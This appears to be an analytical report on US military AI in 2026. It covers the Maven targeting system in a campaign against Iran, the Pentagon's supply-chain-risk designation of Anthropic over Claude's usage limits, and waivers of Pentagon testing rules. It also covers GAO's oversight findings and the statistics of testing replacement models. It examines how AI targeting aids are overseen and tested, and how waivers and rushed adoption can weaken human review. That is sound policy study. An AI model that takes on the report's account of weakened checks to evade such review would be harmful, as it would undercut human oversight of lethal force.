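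The HalluLens benchmark is a poor guide to Maven's error rate. Leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of its short factual questions, but those models came from 2025 or earlier, and the questions tested what they remembered, while a model inside Maven can work from current intelligence reports. A better guide would be a test of the current model on realistic targeting tasks, repeated whenever the model changes.

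### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran, called Operation Epic Fury, began at the end of February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Checking each target could have taken longer than that, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably studied some fixed sites for years. Stanley did not say how many of the targets Maven had found and how many it had only helped to organize.

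Careful review at this pace is possible but takes many people. If one reviewer spent half an hour on each target, 342 targets would take 171 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would need more than 60 people. After the 2025 cuts, Central Command had only one of its 16 civilian-harm specialists left, the staff whose main job was to look for civilians. Other officers and lawyers also review targets, so these targets may still have been checked.

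In the same statement, Stanley said that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. These figures may cover different parts of the process, but he did not say where either measurement began or ended. A faster computer search can give people more time to check each target, but not if commanders use all the time saved to attack more targets.

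Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether this kind of warfare worked but how to extend it to more than three million users. His evidence mostly covered speed, data and the numbers of users and targets. His statement contains no figures for misidentified targets, attacks that staff cancelled after a check, or civilian deaths. After the Gulf War, the Air Force had also counted more successes than its evidence supported, but it had tried to count hits.

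The worst known error of the campaign was the strike on the school in Minab. Early reports blamed outdated intelligence, but they do not establish whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the school. If investigators find that an old record caused the strike, they will also need to find out how the system displayed it and whether the operators could see its age.

Even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 130 mistaken attacks in 13,000 strikes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, investigators would need to check about 300 strikes chosen at random and find no mistakes. This would be little work compared with planning 13,000 strikes, but they would need reliable evidence from the ground, which the military said it often lacked.

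### The protest at Google

Google was one of Project Maven's first contractors. In spring 2018, after its employees learned what the software was for, thousands signed a letter to the chief executive arguing that Google should not be "in the business of war". They wanted the company to leave the project and promise never to build military technology. About a dozen resigned. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which is critical of the administration, still mentions the protests in its account of Maven's origins.

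Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. Supporters argued that better analysis could protect American troops and civilians, and that the United States would fall behind China if its leading companies refused to help. The employees thought the military could still use the technology to help with attacks once it had it.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025. The employees had persuaded Google for several years, but other firms took over the work and the project continued. The employees were right that the military would use Maven for more than flagging images, but that doesn't settle whether Google should have refused, since its engineers could also have stayed and pressed for better tests.

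The Google employees' protest could change what the company sold, but it gave them no say in how the Pentagon tested Maven, because a contractor's employees have no regular route to the officials who accept a weapon's risks. After Google left the project, the people who had objected to it most strongly no longer worked on it.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute was with Anthropic, which wanted to keep working for it. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that the company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual limits that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for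 lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the terms. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude products it considers a danger to its systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

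Central Command was using Claude against Iran during the same days. The two limits apparently did not forbid this, since people were still approving the targets. The dispute was over how the Pentagon might use Claude later and who would decide.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a private company should not have a veto. A software supplier also has more continuing influence than a bomb supplier because it can change its product after the sale. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this argument. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

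Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had not anticipated. Tests could examine the first claim, but the negotiations were about contract terms, so the Pentagon could demand that Anthropic drop the limit without showing that Claude was reliable enough.

The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. It labelled Anthropic a risk, which also barred other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work and made the consequences of refusing much worse. A supplier that sees a danger in a future use of its product now has to consider this penalty before objecting. The Pentagon would answer that it was protecting its systems, not punishing criticism.

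Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allows the department to keep excluding Claude.

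The chief information officer had ordered the department to replace Claude within 180 days, but the work took longer. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department still planned to move the last classified work to other models by October, after the deadline of 2 September. The lawsuits may have affected the schedule. On 1 May the Pentagon had increased the number of suppliers of advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight, which made it less dependent on any one company. Kane and Chaudhry, however, found no matching increase in the staff and facilities for evaluating the models. Experience with Claude in Iran is also only partial evidence of how a replacement will behave.

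On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

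## Testing, review and waivers for military AI, 2020 to 2026

The "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused came from an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, he also told the Pentagon to put new AI models into service within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements Congress has not written into law. By then, the department had spent six years writing rules for AI and had not finished carrying them out.

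### From five principles to 64 tasks

Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles for military AI in February 2020: it was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, people remain responsible for what an AI system does and must try to keep unintended bias out of it. Staff must be able to trace how engineers built the system and what data they used. Testers must check that it is safe and effective for defined uses, and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in ways nobody intended.

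Defining a system's uses matters because a test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. But defining them is hard for a language model, which can switch from summarizing supply reports to ranking targets without new software.

The principles did not specify what program managers should do. In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, set out six areas of work, which she called tenets, including governance, requirements and the workforce. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, turned them into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort". "Responsible AI" was the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the plan assigned CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to write guidance and the services and agencies to carry it out. According to the plan, safety work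 would speed up adoption because troops would take to a tool sooner if they had reason to trust it.

### Who reviews an autonomous weapon?

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for weapons that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons or specify what levels are appropriate.

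A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If engineers later change the software, testers have to check that the weapon's safety features still work.

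Weapons exempt from this senior review include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot's automatic mode, which fired at an American jet in 2003, fits that description. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military urgently needs a weapon, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

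Maven appears to fall outside the directive. A person approves each target it proposes, however quickly, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. The system that helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran therefore did not need the Pentagon's most demanding AI review.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. Under a 2023 law, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so their members may know more than the public does. Crowell & Moring's note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate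 Deployment of AI* (2026), warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. That is possible, but the law firm was writing a week after Trump's order, before anyone outside the government could have seen a draft.

### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "speed wins". He said the Pentagon could not work with models "months or years old", and told CDAO to have suppliers' latest models in use within 30 days of release. Meeting that deadline would also be a main criterion for choosing future models. Hegseth named no test that a model had to pass first, though existing testing rules still applied unless somebody waived them.

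He wanted to eliminate "blockers", and listed data sharing, hiring, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification" among the places to look for them. He may have meant that something was slowing testers down, such as a shortage of test ranges, or that testing itself was in the way. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted at least some testing rules as blockers.

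To deal with them, he told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can't waive operational and live-fire tests of major weapons programs, because Congress requires them by law. But much AI never becomes a major weapons program, and most of the rules written specifically for AI are department policy, including the 2020 principles, the 64 tasks and Directive 3000.09. It is unclear from the memo whether the board could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, since the directive reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary.

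The same under secretary oversees CDAO and the Maven program. An official who has to deliver AI quickly is badly placed to judge whether a test is worth the delay. Hegseth did not say that anyone outside the directorate had to agree to a waiver, that the board had to record its reasons, or that a waiver would expire. The Pentagon's independent testing office has to assess testing waivers in its annual report, but it has lost many of its staff and taken those reports off its public website.

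Hegseth acknowledged that haste carried risks but told the department to treat delay as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He applied this judgement to very different kinds of work. One of his seven priority projects, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Delay may well be the greater risk with software that drafts letters, but that is much less obvious with software that helps choose targets.

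The strategy also changed what managers have an incentive to measure. CDAO was to track how quickly the priority projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions. The department would base funding mainly on use and mission effects. Those effects could include mistakes, but Hegseth did not ask for error rates. He also ordered a funding review for any exercise that did not make meaningful use of AI. This could make it harder to find out whether AI helps a headquarters, because a good way to test that is to give the same problem to a headquarters without it.

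Hegseth redefined Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He told the department not to use models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers, and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. CDAO had 90 days to devise benchmarks for objectivity, and officials had 180 days to put the "any lawful use" wording into contracts. These requirements concern a model's ideological tuning and terms of use, so a targeting model could meet them and still mistake civilian vehicles for military targets.

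He told CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo but did not repeal the 2020 principles. In October GAO still described Responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of ensuring safety and trustworthiness. An official told to follow Responsible AI could now apply either of two definitions.

### Trump's memorandum and a new command

Trump's June memorandum brought back some of the older language. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. The definitions are reasonably demanding. A robust system, for example, maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not designed for.

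The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Given the earlier dispute with Anthropic, the rule's main purpose was presumably to stop suppliers from restricting their models. It could also help testers, because they cannot be sure that the version in use is the one they tested if a supplier can alter a model without telling anyone.

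Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. Hegseth attached no such conditions to the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, so the administration set stricter limits on keeping an uncooperative supplier than on skipping a test.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. They are right about the money. Trump proposed a test range for national security AI, for instance, but only if funds were available. They overstate the lack of responsibility, because he gave the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. However, no single office is responsible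 for the result, and the methods may remain classified. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying only "lip service" to civil liberties.

On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a permanent four-star headquarters for drones and other robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable its organizers issued two months later. They plan to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, talk to Congress about powers to buy equipment by the end of that month, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the organizers wrote that if Congress did not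 act, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had.

Career fields are the kind of promotion path that Stephen Rosen thought made military innovations last. They would also make some officers' careers depend on autonomous weapons. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, so that an enemy spends more on defeating them than the United States spends on replacing them. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, includes nothing about testing. If Congress lets the command buy its own weapons, the command will both choose them and prepare forces to use them, so it will need testers who do not work for its commander.

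Congress could protect some safeguards from waivers by writing them into law, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a rule that both chambers passed and the president signed. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had taken a first step by approving rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The panel's vote did not bind the Pentagon.

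### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO spent two years examining how the Pentagon oversaw Responsible AI. It interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department, including its five armed services, Special Operations Command and several intelligence and defence agencies. Each answered questions about one of its own uses of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* adds that CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher.

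A 2023 memo had authorized ten posts for Responsible AI at CDAO, including an ethicist. Only three had been filled by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the others while CDAO was reorganizing (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The services have their own staff to review systems, but these three people were supposed to provide the guidance and tools that everyone else needed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

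A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during those months, officials in four parts of the department had problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was designing its own oversight and had trouble getting practices from others. The council resumed meeting but still had no charter saying how often it must meet. By April 2026, CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan as unfinished.

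In the survey, four of the ten respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. But all ten had taken at least one governance step, and nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance.

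Ten answers are too few to draw firm conclusions about 378 systems, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Some of the worrying answers may also have innocent explanations, since a project in its early stages may not have a monitoring plan yet, and a requirement can serve the same purpose as a tenet without using its wording.

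Two other answers described obstacles that more paperwork would not remove. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the military does much of its most sensitive work. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. That makes it hard for service members to meet the 2020 principle of traceability.

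The gaps in oversight came before Hegseth's strategy, so none of this shows how the strategy affected safeguards. The council stopped meeting before he took office, and the survey ran from June to August 2025. The 30-day rule then added work to an office with most of its posts empty. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to write the council's charter and deal with the staff shortage. GAO listed both as open.

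### How much testing does a new model need?

The formula for the shuttle's safe flights also shows how much testing a model needs. A model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing. Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

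To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. That standard is not too strict for choosing targets, because at the Iran campaign's average pace of 342 targets a day, a model that failed once in 1,000 times would make a mistake about every three days.

A new model can fail in cases that the old one handled well, so in the worst case the count goes back to zero with every replacement. The table shows what this means if a new model arrives every 30 days, or about twelve times a year, and testers have the whole 30 days to work:

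| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials per model | Trials per day | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 360,000 |

These numbers are minimums, because good models sometimes fail too. A model that fails on average once in 3,000 trials, a third of the one-in-1,000 standard, still has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a 3,000-trial test. After one failure, testers would need about 4,700 trials in all to show that the rate was below one in 1,000, and after two failures about 6,300. They also need separate trials for conditions that might change the result. Maven, for example, once did badly in snow, which 3,000 successful desert trials would not have revealed.

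How long a test takes depends on whether people take part. A computer can run a model on 3,000 stored images or questions overnight. If a trained crew needs half an hour to work through a realistic targeting problem, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours. Repeating those trials every month would occupy nine or ten crews full time.

Hegseth's rule limits the delay after a release but does not require a new model every month. If the Pentagon had one supplier that released a model every four months, testers would repeat their work three times a year. But it now has eight suppliers of advanced AI on its most secret networks. If each released three models a year, a new one would arrive about every 15 days.

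### When can testers reuse old results?

Testers can reuse all 3,000 test cases on the new version, and each counts as a valid new trial if the supplier has not trained or adjusted the model on those cases. The cases have to stay secret, since a model that has learned the answers will pass without being any better at the job. These trials test only the model, so they can't show how crews will respond to it. If the new version is more fluent, crews might accept recommendations they would have questioned before.

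Test results also remain useful for parts of the system that have not changed. Suppose a separate, ordinary program compares every proposed target with the no-strike list, and the AI model cannot bypass it. If testers have already checked that program, they need to confirm only that it still receives the right coordinates from the new model.

Results about the model's own judgement are harder to carry over. One method is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. After a small correction, testers might count each old trial as a fifth of a new one, so the 3,000 clean trials of the old version would stand in for 600, leaving 2,400 to run. If the supplier had trained the model afresh, the right fraction might be close to zero. A program office with 30 days to finish has a reason to choose a large fraction.

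### The case for moving fast

Testing takes time, and Hegseth argues that if China or another rival puts better AI into service first, American troops may die because their own tools are out of date. Trump's memorandum adds that competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight. It offers no evidence for this, but a cautious planner would not assume the opposite.

Delay can also lead to deaths when the older tool is worse. Suppose the model in service fails once in 100 trials and the new one seems to fail about a third as often. If testers insist on showing a failure rate below one in 1,000, the new model can't pass, and crews may be stuck with the old one indefinitely. To show that the new model is better, testers need only about 300 trials without a failure, or about 470 with one failure. They could run those in 30 days, so the deadline may be quite reasonable for a model that replaces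 another in the same job.

But people usually give a better model harder tasks or check it less closely, and then comparing it with its predecessor is no longer enough.

Hegseth's third argument is that the military can learn by giving operators AI, collecting their comments within days and sending out improvements before an enemy can adapt. The US Navy learned much this way with its first carrier and its Combat Information Centers, and the Predator drone proved useful before it passed its tests. This method depends on users seeing when the equipment fails, as submarine captains could in the Pacific and Patriot crews often could not in 1991. An analyst who accepts a wrong identification from an AI model may never learn that it was wrong, so someone must check a sample of the outputs. Three of the ten officials who answered GAO's survey did not know whether their systems would have continuous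 monitoring.

Kane and Chaudhry accept part of the case for speed. They think many of the barriers that the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal", and they want AI to spread through the whole force. But they object that the department hasn't built up its capacity to evaluate models at the same pace. They argue that rushed evaluation could slow adoption, because operators who can't predict when a model will fail may stop using it.

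Hegseth's seven priority projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, and by August the department had said nothing about their progress. A lack of testers may have caused the delay, but the war with Iran or ordinary technical trouble could explain it equally well. Whatever the cause, the power to waive rules was evidently not enough to produce results on time.

More testers, secure computers and stored test cases would let the Pentagon decide sooner without skipping the test. The department plans to spend more than $1.5 billion in one year on expanding access to Maven, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle.

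### Britain's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own AI rules in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which is binding on the ministry's staff. Each of the ministry's main organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it uses AI. Project teams must assess the risks of each use and keep reviewing them while the system is in service, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. JSP 936 sets no deadline for adopting a supplier's latest model.

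The American plan of 2022 similarly had the services and agencies name officials to lead their work on Responsible AI, which was one of the first of its 64 tasks they completed. But Britain's senior officers also account for their work in public. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their progress on governance, risk management and training. Because the ministry is describing its own arrangements, this is weak evidence that British systems are any safer. JSP 936 is also policy and not law, so a British defence secretary could relax it much as Hegseth relaxed the American rules.
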